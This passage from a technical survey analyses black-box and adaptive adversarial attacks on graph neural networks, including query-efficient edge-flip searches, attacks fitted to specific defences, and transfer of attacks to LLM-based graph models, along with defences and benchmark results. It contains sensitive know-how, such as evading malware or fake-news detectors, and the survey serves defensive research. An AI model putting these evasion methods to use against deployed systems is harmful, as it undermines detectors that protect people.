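|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GF-Attack | Edges at the target | 0 | No | In the formula | Works as a graph filter |
| General DeepWalk attack | Edges anywhere | 0 | No | No | DeepWalk, with its window and vector length |
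| A_class | Edges at the target | 0 | Yes | No | DeepWalk and a classifier trained on its vectors |
| STACK | Edges anywhere | 0 | No | No | None, apart from a choice of k |
| SPAC | Edges anywhere | 0 | No | No | GCN's filter |
| InfMax-Unif | Features of selected nodes | 0 | In the tests, for ε | In the tests, for ε | Averages over neighbours |
| PEA | New nodes and their links | 1 | No | No | Uses the edge weights as given |

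STACK and SPAC need the least information, but they cannot aim at a particular node's class because they use neither features nor labels. Both groups measured only the average damage across a graph. An attacker who wants one loan approved would have to adapt these methods, as Xu and colleagues did when they combined STACK's bound with Nettack, and would then need labels.

Every attacker in the table except PEA's needs the full edge list. PEA uses the outputs for all nodes and, for the budget, the number of nodes and their average degree. An operator who hides the graph but publishes a score for every user would stop the other six attackers but not PEA's.

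## Attacks that use a limited number of queries

An attacker can learn whether an edge flip worked only by seeing the victim model's output for the altered graph. If the flip failed, the attacker can try another. Queries also reduce what the attacker needs to know about the model. GF-Attack, which makes no queries, assumes that the victim filters node data along the edges, whereas a search guided by outputs can work against any model that returns them.

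Mu, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attack Against Graph Neural Networks* that companies offering models as an online service often charge for each query. Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021) add in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* that making many queries raises an attacker's risk of detection.

### The cost of testing every flip

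In a graph with n nodes, testing each of a target node's possible edge flips once takes n − 1 queries, or 2,707 on Cora. If the attacker needs two flips, there are about 3.66 million possible pairs on Cora.

How much an attacker can reduce the number of queries depends on what the model returns. Suppose it gives a paper a score of 0.70 for the correct class and 0.20 for the strongest rival. One flip changes the scores to 0.55 and 0.35, and another changes them to 0.69 and 0.21. Neither flip changes the predicted class, so an attacker who gets only hard labels cannot tell the two flips apart. An attacker who gets scores keeps the first flip and looks for another to add.

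On Cora, an attacker who picks flips one at a time can choose two with 2,707 + 2,706 = 5,413 queries, although the best first flip may not belong to the best pair. If the attacker sees only hard labels and no single flip changes the prediction, the first 2,707 answers are all the same, and the attacker may have to test the 3.66 million pairs.

However, an attacker only needs a flip that works, not necessarily the best one. If 5% of the candidate flips fool the model, 50 random tries have a 92% chance of including at least one of them, however large the graph is. Random search is therefore a strong baseline for any method meant to save queries, and it does surprisingly well in several of the experiments below.

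### RL-S2V: learning on some targets, attacking others

Dai and colleagues save queries by training an attacker on some targets and reusing it on others. They treat an attack as a decision process in which the state is the partly altered graph and the target, and each action adds or deletes an edge. After a fixed number of edge changes, the attacker queries the victim model and receives a reward of 1 if the model misclassifies the target and −1 if it does not. Because the reward comes at the end, each attempt needs one query, and the model only has to return its predicted label. If the model also returns scores, the attacker can use the model's loss as the reward instead.

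The attacker uses these rewards to learn a Q-function, which estimates the final reward of an action if all later choices are the best possible. Scoring every possible edge on Cora would take 3.67 million estimates per step, so RL-S2V picks the two ends of the edge in turn. One Q-function scores every node as the first end, and a second scores every node as the other end, given the first. This takes about 2n estimates for a graph with n nodes, or 5,416 on Cora. The attacker's own neural network computes these estimates, so they require no queries to the target model.

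The attacker learns a single pair of Q-functions for all targets, so it can attack a target without querying the model about it. In the node classification tests, the attacker could only delete one edge within two steps of the target. The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, next to the largest fall possible with one permitted deletion per target. Finance is the e-commerce graph, which has 2.4 million nodes.

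| Graph | Feedback on the targets: RL-S2V | Largest possible | No feedback on the targets: random deletion | RL-S2V | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 8.9 | 9.1 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| Cora | 9.8 | 10.3 | 1.8 | 5.2 | 9.4 |
| Pubmed | 7.1 | 8.1 | 1.4 | 6.4 | 9.4 |
| Finance | 3.2 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

With feedback, RL-S2V did 88% to 98% of the possible damage. Without it, the share fell to between 55% and 68% on the citation graphs but stayed at 93% on Finance.

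RL-S2V may not have saved any queries on the targets it could query. If every paper had four neighbours, about 16 edges would be within two steps of a target, so an attacker could find the best one by testing all 16. The real number is higher, because neighbours tend to have more edges than the average node, but it is probably still small for most targets. Dai and colleagues also tested a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate attacks by combining and altering the best of them. It kept 100 candidates for 10 rounds, up to 1,000 evaluations per target, which is probably more than an exhaustive search would have needed for most papers. The learned attacker is more useful when it can add edges, since there are then thousands of candidates, or when it cannot query the target at all.

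The attack transferred better in a test on whole graphs. Dai and colleagues generated random graphs with one, two or three separate parts and trained a model, structure2vec, to count the parts. The number of parts is easy to compute, so they could rule out any change that altered a graph's true class. The table gives the victim model's accuracy for different numbers of message-passing rounds, K.

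| Nodes per graph | K | No attack | Random changes | RL-S2V, graphs it could query | RL-S2V, new graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–20 | 2 | 93.2% | 78.7% | 42.9% | 44.0% |
| 15–20 | 5 | 99.1% | 97.7% | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| 40–50 | 5 | 97.9% | 85.7% | 49.5% | 44.7% |
| 90–100 | 5 | 98.2% | 82.8% | 64.7% | 61.3% |

The attacker did about as well on 150 new graphs as on the 1,500 it could query. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model makes consistent mistakes. Transfer was probably easier here than on Cora because one procedure generated all the graphs. RL-S2V did little damage to the small graphs at K = 5, perhaps because five rounds are enough for a node to receive information from most of its part of the graph.

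### The bandit attack: fifty queries per target

*Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* presents an attack that by default makes 50 queries per target node, less than 2% of the 2,707 candidate edge flips on Cora. The attack needs the model's output scores. It is named after bandit problems, in which a gambler learns which slot machine pays best only by playing, and each possible set of edge flips corresponds to a slot machine.

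The attacker replaces the yes-or-no choice for each of the N nodes with a number between 0 and 1, and collects these numbers in a vector v that starts at zero. The loss L is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, with a lower limit of −κ. The attacker tries to minimize L over repeated rounds.

1. He draws a random direction u of length one.
2. He adds a small multiple of it to v, giving v + δu.
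3. He flips the target's edges to the B nodes with the largest entries in this vector and queries the model once.
4. He estimates the gradient as (N/δ) · L · u, takes a step against it, and moves the result back into the permitted range.

The estimate in step 4 is crude, but it points the right way when averaged over many random directions. ZOO, an older method of estimating gradients from outputs, tests every entry separately. According to the paper, this takes 2N queries per round (5,416 on Cora), while the bandit attack needs one.

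The tests used 100 correctly classified targets per graph and averaged 30 runs. With up to five flips and 50 queries, the bandit attack made GCN and SGC misclassify more than 80% of the targets, sometimes more than 90%. A version of RL-S2V that used the same loss as its reward reached at most 80% and needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries to match the bandit attack. With equal numbers of queries, the bandit attack's success rate was 10% to 20% higher. The paper does not explain how it counted RL-S2V's training queries, so the comparison could favour either attack.

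The attacker also had a budget, 25 units by default, and changing an edge used between 1 and 5 units. On Citeseer, raising the number of permitted flips from four to six made no difference when the budget was 20 units.

With the published settings, the estimated gradient can hardly guide the search. The step size is 10⁻⁴ and δ is 10⁻⁶, so on Cora each update multiplies L · u by 10⁻⁴ × 2,708/10⁻⁶, or about 270,000. The entries of v cannot exceed 0.3, so the update far outweighs everything from earlier rounds. Once the result is back in the permitted range, v marks the five nodes for which the last random direction was most negative. If the algorithm runs as printed, the attacker tries a new random set of five flips in almost every round until one works. The size of the loss does not affect the choice, so hard labels would work as well as scores.

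Such a search could still reach the reported success rates. If, for every target, 3.2% of all possible sets of five flips fooled the model, 50 random tries would succeed on about 80% of the targets. The bandit attack beat a random attack in the paper's tests, but the random attack changed connections between random pairs of nodes, and most such pairs would not include the target. A fairer baseline would try 50 random sets of five flips to the target's own connections.

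The attack also has a proven bound on its regret, which is the total loss over T rounds minus the loss from using the best set of flips every time. The regret grows no faster than √N · T^(3/4), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of queries grows.

The regret bound is uninformative for 50 queries on Cora. Even with a constant factor of 1, it limits total regret to about 978, but the loss lies between −1 and 1, so regret over 50 rounds cannot exceed 100 anyway. The bound becomes informative only after N²/16 queries, or about 458,000, which is 169 times as many as testing every candidate once would take.

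The theorem also assumes that the loss is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a dip above the lowest point. The loss of a graph neural network is usually not convex, and the paper leaves the general case to future work.

The proof also has a problem with its step size, R₂δ/(N√T) − δ, where R₂ is the radius of a ball that contains all permitted choices. With five flips, a radius of √5 is enough, but it makes the step size negative, so the attacker would move towards a higher loss. A radius large enough to make the step size positive would make the regret bound larger than the trivial one. The bandit attack is therefore supported only by its experiments.

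### Hard labels on whole graphs

Mu and colleagues attack models that classify whole graphs and return only a hard label. For example, a malware detector may represent a program as a graph and decide whether it is harmful. A malware author can submit altered versions of a program until one passes. The author knows every edge of the program's graph, so this setting avoids the doubtful assumption that an outsider can see a whole network.

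The label changes only at the boundary between two classes, so the attacker measures the distance to it. They assign a number to every pair of nodes and flip the pairs whose number reaches 0.5. These numbers form a direction. As the attacker scales them up from zero, more pairs reach 0.5, until at some distance the predicted class changes. A binary search finds that distance with one query per step.

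A shorter distance does not always mean fewer flips. For example, with only two pairs of nodes, two directions might both reach the boundary at a distance of 0.71. The attacker flips one pair if the values at the boundary are 0.61 and 0.35, but flips both if the values are 0.5 and 0.5. Mu and colleagues therefore minimise an objective that accounts for direction as well as distance.

The attack first uses the structure of the graph to find a starting point with few flips, then improves it repeatedly. On NCI1, a set of chemical compounds, the initial search cut the search time by about 85% compared with other search strategies and raised the success rate by around 50%. In each improvement step, the attacker tries Q small random changes of direction and moves towards those that help.

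Measuring the distance for every trial direction would take a binary search each time, but the attacker only needs to know whether the distance grows or shrinks, which takes one query. With Q trial directions per step, T improvement steps take roughly T × Q queries, plus a binary search in each step and the initial search. For example, 50 steps with 20 trial directions each would take more than 1,000 queries per graph. On IMDB, a set of social graphs from the film industry, this shortcut reduced the number of queries to 13.9% of what the attack needs without it. A reduction to about one seventh is plausible if the binary searches it replaces took about seven steps each.

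On NCI1, the attack by Mu and colleagues fooled the model on about 92% of the test graphs, compared with about 75% for RL-S2V, under the same 10% limit on edge changes. They describe this limit as a share of the graph's edges, but their formula divides by the number of possible pairs of nodes, so it is unclear which they used. For a compound with 30 atoms and 32 bonds, the limit would be three changes under the first reading and 43 under the second. The second reading fits the results better, because their attack changed 4.33 edges on average and the random attack changed about ten times as many.

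The low average number of changes suggests that the attack needs far less than the full budget. But changing four bonds in a small compound may produce a different compound, for which the model's new answer might be right.

### Bayesian optimisation

Wan and colleagues also attack models that classify whole graphs, but their attack, GRABNEL, needs the victim model's output scores. It builds a statistical model that predicts, with little compute, how much each change would harm the victim, and then queries the victim on only the most promising changes. This approach, called Bayesian optimisation, is common when each test takes a lot of time or resources.

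The attacker describes each candidate graph by counting local patterns. He replaces every node's label with a code for its own label and those of its neighbours, repeats this several times and counts how often each code occurs. Linear regression then predicts the loss from these counts and estimates the uncertainty of the prediction. A genetic algorithm searches for the graph with the best combination of predicted loss and uncertainty, without querying the victim. The attacker then queries the victim about this graph, adds the answer to the regression data and repeats the process. The regression can be fitted to few answers because it has no neural network to train.

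GRABNEL chooses edge flips one at a time. The attacker first queries the model on graphs that differ from the original by one flip. If none of them fools the model within the queries allotted to that step, the attacker keeps the most damaging flip and searches for another. The attacker can also undo earlier flips, and stops as soon as the model's prediction changes.

The attacker may make 40 queries for each permitted flip, and at most 20,000 per graph. A graph with 40 nodes has 780 possible pairs, so 40 queries cover about 5% of the candidates for each flip. But Wan and colleagues allow up to 0.03n² flips, which is 48 for this graph, so the attacker has 1,920 queries in total, enough to test every single flip twice. The same is true of any graph with fewer than about 129 nodes, the size at which the 20,000 cap takes effect. Forty-eight flips could also be a large share of the edges in a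 sparse graph.

The table gives the accuracy of two victim models, GCN and the graph isomorphism network (GIN), after different attacks. The genetic search is by Dai and colleagues. The gradient attack needs full access to the model.

| Graphs | Victim | No attack | Random search | Genetic search | GRABNEL | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-M | GCN | 50.5% | 47.4% | 47.8% | 45.2% | 39.3% |
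| PROTEINS | GCN | 71.7% | 19.5% | 14.9% | 10.8% | 50.6% |
| COLLAB | GCN | 79.7% | 67.0% | 58.6% | 35.4% | 36.7% |
| IMDB-M | GIN | 48.9% | 40.4% | 39.7% | 38.2% | 37.6% |
| PROTEINS | GIN | 70.5% | 23.2% | 15.5% | 10.7% | 11.9% |
| COLLAB | GIN | 80.8% | 73.0% | 72.3% | 57.3% | 54.0% |

GRABNEL lowered accuracy more than the other two black-box searches in all six cases and more than the gradient attack in three. Its lead is largest on COLLAB, whose graphs are larger. On PROTEINS, random search lowered the GCN's accuracy by 52 points and GRABNEL by 61, so most of the damage did not require a careful choice of flips. Graph U-Net, a third victim model, lost less accuracy on PROTEINS, falling from 79.5% to 75.0% under random search and to 58.8% under GRABNEL.

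Wan and colleagues also tested how much of the attack's success comes from making one flip at a time. They removed the regression and picked candidates at random, but still added a second flip only when single flips had failed. On some tasks this random search had nearly the same final success rate, although the full method was better overall and needed fewer queries. This fits the arithmetic above, because random search finds a working flip quickly when such flips are common, so a statistical model helps more when they are rare.

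In another test, the attacker added new nodes to trick a GCN that detects fake news. Each graph showed how a story spread on Twitter, with accounts as nodes and replies or retweets as edges. The attacker could not change existing accounts or connections, but could add new accounts, up to 5% of the number in the graph, each with about as many connections as an average account. This reduced the detector's effectiveness by a third. The attacker almost never made the new accounts reply to the original tweet, and mostly connected them to accounts at the edge of the discussion, which have few neighbours. Random search also did fairly well, because these graphs are small enough for an attacker to test most options eventually.

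The flips that GRABNEL found often shared a node or lay close together. When the attacker could add edges only between nodes at most two steps apart, the success rate on PROTEINS hardly changed. An attacker could therefore use fewer queries by trying such pairs first. Wan and colleagues also suggest combining GRABNEL with knowledge of the victim's architecture, using the scores from Ma, Ding and Mei's attack to try the most vulnerable nodes first. Similarly, in node classification, an attacker could rank the 2,707 flips with GF-Attack and query the victim only on the top 50.

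### EvA: an evolutionary search with half a million evaluations

*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) returns to the genetic algorithm, which Dai and colleagues had used only as a baseline. Its Evolutionary Attack works with any model whose outputs the attacker can see. It attacks all the test nodes at once, with a shared budget of flips, instead of a single target.

The attacker begins with 1,024 random lists of edges to flip and queries the model about each. He then combines the better lists by joining part of one to part of another, changes some entries at random and repeats the process 500 times. He judges each list by the model's accuracy on the test nodes, so he needs only hard labels from the model, but he must also know the correct classes of these nodes.

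Two changes made the old method much stronger. First, the attacker measures success by the model's accuracy, which counts each misclassified node only once. Dai and colleagues used the model's loss, which keeps rising when the attacker pushes an already misclassified node further from its correct class, so part of the budget is wasted. Second, each randomly added edge must connect to at least one test node that the model still classifies correctly.

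On Cora-ML, with a budget of 10% of the edges at the test nodes, the basic genetic algorithm lowered the GCN's accuracy from 81.1% to 76.9%. Changing only the search method lowered it to 68.8%, changing only the objective lowered it to 48.3%, and changing both lowered it to 42.0%. The choice of objective therefore mattered much more than the search method.

PRBCD, the best earlier attack, uses gradients and full access to the model. The table gives the GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML after both attacks.

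| Budget | PRBCD | EvA |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 5% | 66.5% | 53.0% |
| 10% | 58.5% | 42.0% |
| 20% | 47.2% | 35.4% |

On average across the experiments, EvA lowered accuracy by about 11 points more than the best earlier attack. Akhondzadeh and colleagues attribute this partly to gradients not capturing how flips interact. Two flips that each lower the loss on their own can raise it together. Testing whole sets of flips accounts for these interactions.

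EvA evaluates 1,024 candidates in each of 500 steps, or about 512,000 altered graphs. Cora-ML's test set has about 281 nodes, so EvA uses roughly 1,800 evaluations per target, about two thirds of the 2,809 needed to test each possible edge flip at a target once. This is not a limited number of queries in any useful sense, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that so many passes through the model can be unrealistic. They leave a more efficient version to future work.

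EvA saves computing time by joining all 1,024 altered graphs into one large graph, which the model processes in a single pass, so the attack takes 500 passes. But for a network of 2,810 nodes, each pass contains 2.9 million nodes, which an operator would almost certainly notice. EvA is better suited to developers looking for weaknesses in their own model, or to an attacker who has trained a copy of the victim model.

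EvA's search does not work well with hard labels alone when the target is a single node. Accuracy on one node is either 0 or 1, so every failed set of flips gives the same result, and a genetic algorithm does no better than random search. Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore use a loss based on the model's scores. EvA then did better than PRBCD with a budget of two or more flips, but worse with one. With up to ten flips on Cora-ML, EvA failed on 2 nodes, compared with 16 for PRBCD.

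### What one query returns

A query can return anything from one label to the scores of every node, so the number of queries alone does not show how much an attacker learns.

| Attack | Queries | Answer to each query |
|---|---|---|
| Testing every single flip on Cora | 2,707 per target | The target's label |
| RL-S2V | Training total not reported, then none for new targets | The target's label |
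| Genetic search by Dai and colleagues | Up to 1,000 per target | The target's scores |
| Bandit attack | 50 per target | The target's scores |
| Hard-label attack by Mu and colleagues | One per trial direction, plus binary searches | The graph's label |
| GRABNEL | 40 per permitted flip, at most 20,000 per graph | The graph's scores |
| EvA | About 512,000 for the whole test set | The labels of all test nodes |

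On Cora, the single query in Kohli and Sikdar's node-injection attack returns 2,708 sets of scores, compared with the 50 that the bandit attack gets for one target. To limit what attackers can learn, an operator should limit the number of nodes scored per query as well as the number of queries.

Who holds the graph also affects how easily an attacker can query the model. A malware author can test a thousand versions of his own program without anyone else seeing them, unless the detector's operator keeps a record. A user of a social network usually has to make a connection before he can see its effect on his score. Fifty queries with five flips each could require him to add or delete 250 connections, even if the final attack keeps only five.

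## How the attacks fare against defences and realistic conditions

The published tests of GF-Attack used models with no defence and let the attacker add or delete any edge at the target. In practice, an operator can add a defence, and few attackers can change edges so freely. Both should reduce the damage, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the defence.

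### Four kinds of defence

Chang, Rong and colleagues (2021) compared several defences on the same attacked graphs in *Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks*. Chang also led the work on GF-Attack, but this comparison used Nettack and Metattack. In the tests below, Nettack poisoned the graph with one edge flip per target. The GCN classified every target correctly before the attack, so each figure is the share of targets it still classified correctly afterwards.

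| Graph | No defence | GCN-Jaccard | GCN-SVD | GNNGuard | GCN-LFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 35.0% | 67.5% | 70.0% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Citeseer | 42.5% | 62.5% | 82.5% | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| Pubmed | 45.0% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 77.5% | 82.5% |

Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which is consistent with a set of 40 targets, so a gap of 2.5 points would be one target paper. Entezari and colleagues proposed GCN-SVD, which trains a GCN on a low-rank copy of the graph.

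GCN-Jaccard deletes edges between dissimilar nodes before training. For each edge, it divides the number of words the two papers share by the number that occur in either, and deletes the edge if the result does not exceed a threshold. In the four-paper graph, a false citation between papers 1 and 4 scores 0 because they share no words, while every genuine citation scores 0.5 or 1, so a threshold of 0 removes only the false one. On Cora, this defence nearly doubled the share of correctly classified targets. GNNGuard applies the same idea in each layer of the model. It compares the current vectors of linked nodes, drops the edge if their cosine similarity is below 0.1, and weights the remaining edges by similarity.

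Pro-GNN learns a cleaned graph while it trains the GCN, starting from the attacked edges and adjusting their weights. Penalties keep the new graph close to the attacked one, sparse, low-rank and smooth, meaning that linked nodes have similar features. Against Metattack on Cora, Pro-GNN raised the GCN's accuracy from 70.1% to 77.3%. GCN-Jaccard reached 76.0% with far less computation. Chang and colleagues left Pro-GNN out of the tests on their two other graphs because it takes too long on large graphs.

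A defender can also change the filter. Chang and colleagues use the same first-order eigenvalue formula as GF-Attack to work out when an edge flip moves low frequencies less than high ones. They find that this happens only if the low frequencies fall within a certain "robust interval". A condition is necessary because the smoother component can be the less stable one. In the four-node path, for example, adding the edge 1–4 moves the eigenvalue 0.5 to 0 and leaves −1 unchanged.

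Their theory assumes that the eigenvectors of Â have no negative entries. Taken literally, this cannot hold in a connected graph with more than one node, because the eigenvector for the eigenvalue 1 is positive everywhere and the others are orthogonal to it, so each must have a negative entry. The support for the defence therefore comes from experiments.

The defence, GCN-LFR, trains a second network that shares the GCN's weights but uses only the smoothest eigenvectors and learns their responses. Each round trains one of the two networks, chosen at random. The ordinary GCN then makes the predictions, so the filter changes only during training.

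GCN-LFR did best on Cora and Pubmed in the table. Chang and colleagues write that it beats the other defences in all settings, but GCN-SVD did better on Citeseer. Their figures for Metattack on Cora also conflict. GCN-LFR raises accuracy from 70.1% to 77.7% in one comparison and from 77.1% to 79.1% in another, gains of 7.6 and 2.0 points. *Mid-GCN*, from *Robust Mid-Pass Filtering Graph Convolutional Networks* (2023), instead keeps the middle frequencies of the spectrum, on the theory that they withstand attacks better than low or high ones.

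Adversarial training exposes the model to worst-case changes while it learns. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *TrustGLM*, tried it on LLaGA and GraphPrompter, two models that pass information about a graph to a large language model. They computed the changes from gradients, either in one step (FGSM) or in several (PGD). Nettack had cut LLaGA's accuracy on Cora from 87.8% to 50.0%. After adversarial training, accuracy under the same attack fell further, to 47.6% with FGSM and 36.5% with PGD. GraphPrompter's accuracy under attack rose from 60.5% to 62.6% with FGSM and 66.1% with PGD, but its accuracy without an attack rose too, which accounts for part of the gain. *TrustGLM* describes the training changes as edge flips, but the experiments added noise to the models' numerical inputs, so the training may have prepared LLaGA for the wrong kind of change.

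Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, consider adversarial training against edge changes an unsolved problem. The training should start from a clean graph, but after poisoning the operator no longer has one, and training on variations of the poisoned graph might even reinforce the attack. They attribute the gains others have reported to additional techniques, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

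### Attacks fitted to the defence

Researchers usually test a defence with an attack designed for an undefended GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that this tests very little, because the attacker has made no attempt to get past the defence. Their adaptive attacks take the defence into account. The attacker knows the model, its parameters, the data and the defence, and is limited only by the budget.

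"Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?" sorts 49 published defences into categories and tests seven popular ones, chosen before any experiment was run, including GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD, Pro-GNN and GNNGuard. It tests each with an attack designed for that defence, on Cora-ML and Citeseer with five random splits of the labels. The attacks on single nodes used 120 targets per split, each with between 1 and 25 neighbours, and could change up to twice as many edges as the target had neighbours. The attacks on the whole test set changed up to 15% of the edges.

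GCN-Jaccard took about half an hour to break. The attacker only has to ignore every edge that the defence would delete and pick the best remaining ones.

GCN-SVD took three days. An ordinary attack wastes its budget on edges that disappear from the low-rank copy, and the decomposition makes gradients unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore estimate how much of each edge would survive. Let P be the matrix that projects onto the main eigenvectors of A, the ones that the defence keeps. The weight of a possible edge between i and j is

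W_ij = (P_ii + P_jj)/2.

The attacker multiplies the estimated effect of each flip by this weight. Edges to nodes with many neighbours were especially effective. After the attacker changed 2% of the edges in Cora-ML, GCN-SVD's accuracy was below 24%.

To compare defences across budgets, they plotted accuracy against the budget and measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of a model that ignores edges. For single targets, they used the whole area under the curve. These areas measure robustness, and adaptive attacks reduced them by an average of 40% compared with non-adaptive attacks. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN tuned in the same way. GRAND, which trains on randomly altered features, and a defence that replaces the average over neighbours with a kind of median kept some advantage in some settings, but less than originally reported.

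This undermines defences that rely on a single property to identify attacked edges. *GPromptShield* (2026) gives the same explanation, that attackers can make their changes satisfy that property. It points to an approach by Li and colleagues, who train a detector on edges generated by attacks to learn what makes them unusual. Such a detector still learns from particular attacks, so it also needs testing against attacks adapted to it.

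### Why a no-query attacker cannot adapt

An attacker who cannot see a model's parameters or query it cannot compute gradients through a defence or find its weak points by trial and error. The strongest attack on single nodes in the tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues relied mostly on trial and error. It evaluated the defended model for every possible edge flip at the target and its neighbours, made the most damaging one, and repeated this. For a target with four neighbours in their version of Cora-ML, which has 2,485 nodes, this takes about 12,400 evaluations for each flip made.

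For some defences, the only thing a no-query attacker doesn't know is which defence is in use. GCN-Jaccard's rule depends on the features, and the weights W_ij depend on the edges and on how many eigenvectors the defence keeps. A GF-Attack attacker has the adjacency and feature matrices, so they could exclude the candidates that one of these defences would remove.

An attacker who can flip only one edge would have to guess which defence to prepare for. Connecting the target to high-degree nodes works well against GCN-SVD, whereas an undefended GCN is most sensitive to new connections to low-degree nodes. Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard and GRAND. This makes sense for GNNGuard, because a filter can remove a false edge but cannot restore a missing one. Mujkanovic and colleagues think it unlikely that any one set of changes gets past all defences.

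GF-Attack's formula probably leads it to choose edge flips that common defences catch. When the eigenvalues it counts are close to −1, it favours adding edges without checking whether the two papers have similar features, so GCN-Jaccard or GNNGuard could remove many of the added edges. It also tries to enlarge the part of the filter that a low-rank approximation misses, and GCN-SVD discards much the same kind of detail. These are inferences from the formulas, and neither defence study mentioned here tested GF-Attack.

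If a defended model lost only one point of accuracy to GF-Attack, the defence might be strong, or the attacker might not have known about it. Any attack gives an upper limit on robustness, since a better attack may do more damage, and the limit is loose when the attack is designed without labels or knowledge of the defence. The result would still be useful to an operator whose attackers are outsiders, unless they learned which defence the operator uses. That is easier to learn if the defence comes from a public library and runs with its default settings.

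The adaptive figures have the opposite limitation, because they assume an attacker who knows everything about the model and the data. Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely in practice, so attacks transferred from another model remain relevant to security. The attack designed for a given model was the strongest in 15 of 16 cases, but changes designed for Pro-GNN also did much damage to other defences. The researchers published their altered graphs as a minimum test that any robust defence should pass, though a defence that passes may still fall to an attack designed for it.

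### The 2026 benchmark

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (May 2026) takes a different view of a realistic test, assuming that neither the attacker nor the defender knows the other's method. It does not cover attacks tailored to each defence. The researchers ran more than 453,000 experiments on six graphs with seven attacks, including a simple baseline. The abstract gives eight defences, but the description of the experiments lists nine defended models.

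For each model, they drew five random splits of the labels, tuned the settings on validation data and trained the model three times per split. Each time, they attacked 50 correctly classified nodes: ten with the highest degree, ten with the lowest degree, ten with the widest margin, ten with the narrowest margin and ten chosen at random. The table gives the share of targets misclassified after one edge flip under evasion. The baseline, L¹D-RND, picks the nodes to connect or disconnect by their degree and features. PRBCD, the gradient attack that EvA later outperformed, was not adapted to the defence here.

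| Graph | Victim | L¹D-RND | Nettack | PRBCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 13.2% | 29.6% | 32.1% |
| Cora | GNNGuard | 6.3% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Citeseer | GCN | 15.2% | 28.1% | 34.5% |
| Citeseer | GNNGuard | 4.7% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| Pubmed | GCN | 10.9% | 33.7% | 29.6% |
| Pubmed | GNNGuard | 6.5% | 2.9% | 4.3% |

GNNGuard removed most of the damage and most of the difference between elaborate attacks and the baseline. On Pubmed, the baseline did more than twice as much damage to GNNGuard as Nettack did. Across the defended models on the three citation graphs, the baseline was the most effective attack in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Choosing edges carefully apparently helps attackers little if they choose them for the wrong model.

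Poisoning harmed undefended models more than evasion did. With one flip, Nettack's average misclassification rate over the three citation graphs and four models was 27.8% under evasion and 32.5% under poisoning. Some of the difference may not be due to the attack, because the researchers retrained the model on the altered graph in the poisoning tests, and retraining alone can change the prediction for a paper with a narrow margin.

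The low figures for GNNGuard need qualifying, because Mujkanovic and colleagues could attack it well only after rearranging its filtering step so that gradients could reach the edges it removes. The benchmark's version of PRBCD that attacks defended models directly did only marginally better than the ordinary one, but it was a general method, not an attack built around each defence. GNNGuard can also resist attacks trivially. On Chameleon, a graph in which most edges join nodes of different classes, it deleted every edge, so no flip could change a prediction and all attacks scored exactly zero.

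The researchers criticise earlier evaluations for using fixed splits, tuning models to suit the attack, and testing new attacks under better conditions than old ones. They also say the usual set of 40 targets, which Nettack introduced, contains too few nodes with many neighbours. Even without a defence, attacks caused only 5% to 28% of the nodes with the most neighbours to be misclassified. Choosing the victim model's settings properly also changed the misclassification rate, by 15 points on average for one attack on a graph isomorphism network.

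GF-Attack's published results have similar gaps, such as no description of the targets. The benchmark cannot fill these gaps because it leaves out GF-Attack and tests grey-box attackers, who have the training labels and can train a surrogate model.

The baseline comes closest to the restricted setting. If it needs no labels, as its description suggests, an attacker with only the edges and features could use it. On Cora under evasion, it fooled the GCN on 13.2% of the targets. In its 2021 tests, GF-Attack lowered the GCN's accuracy under evasion by 4.76 points, or about 6% of the papers that the model had classified correctly. But the baseline's targets were easier, because a fifth of them were the papers with the narrowest margins. Running both attacks on the same targets would show whether the eigenvalue calculation is worthwhile.

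### Transfer to models that use a language model

A no-query attack has to work on models the attacker did not design it for. *TrustGLM* tests this for structure attacks on much newer models. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues trained a GCN on the same labelled data as the victim models, used it to choose edge flips, and tested the victims on the altered graphs. Nettack and the local version of PRBCD altered the graph separately for each target, while the global version of PRBCD made one altered graph for all targets. The table gives accuracy.

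| Graph | Victim | No attack | Nettack | PRBCD, local | PRBCD, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | LLaGA | 87.82% | 50.00% | 62.18% | 74.91% |
| Cora | GraphPrompter | 67.71% | 60.52% | 60.52% | 64.94% |
| Pubmed | LLaGA | 89.02% | 56.57% | 78.35% | 81.85% |
| Pubmed | GraphPrompter | 94.35% | 94.14% | 94.19% | 94.30% |

The attack transferred strongly to LLaGA, which receives a sequence of nodes sampled from the target's neighbourhood. It hardly affected GraphPrompter on Pubmed, where the text of a paper may be enough to classify it. A third model, GraphTranslator, classified only 24.5% of Cora's papers correctly even without an attack, so its results are weak evidence about the attack.

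Zhang, Sheng and colleagues conclude that structure attacks do more harm to models that rely more on structure. That fits the table, but LLaGA's reliance on the graph did not protect it from changes to the text. Replacing a few words in the papers' text cut its accuracy on Cora to 46.7%, slightly below its accuracy under Nettack.

These experiments show that edge flips chosen for a simple GCN can harm a very different model. The GCN learned from labels, so the experiments do not show that flips chosen without labels would transfer as well.

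### Seeing the graph, changing it and staying unnoticed

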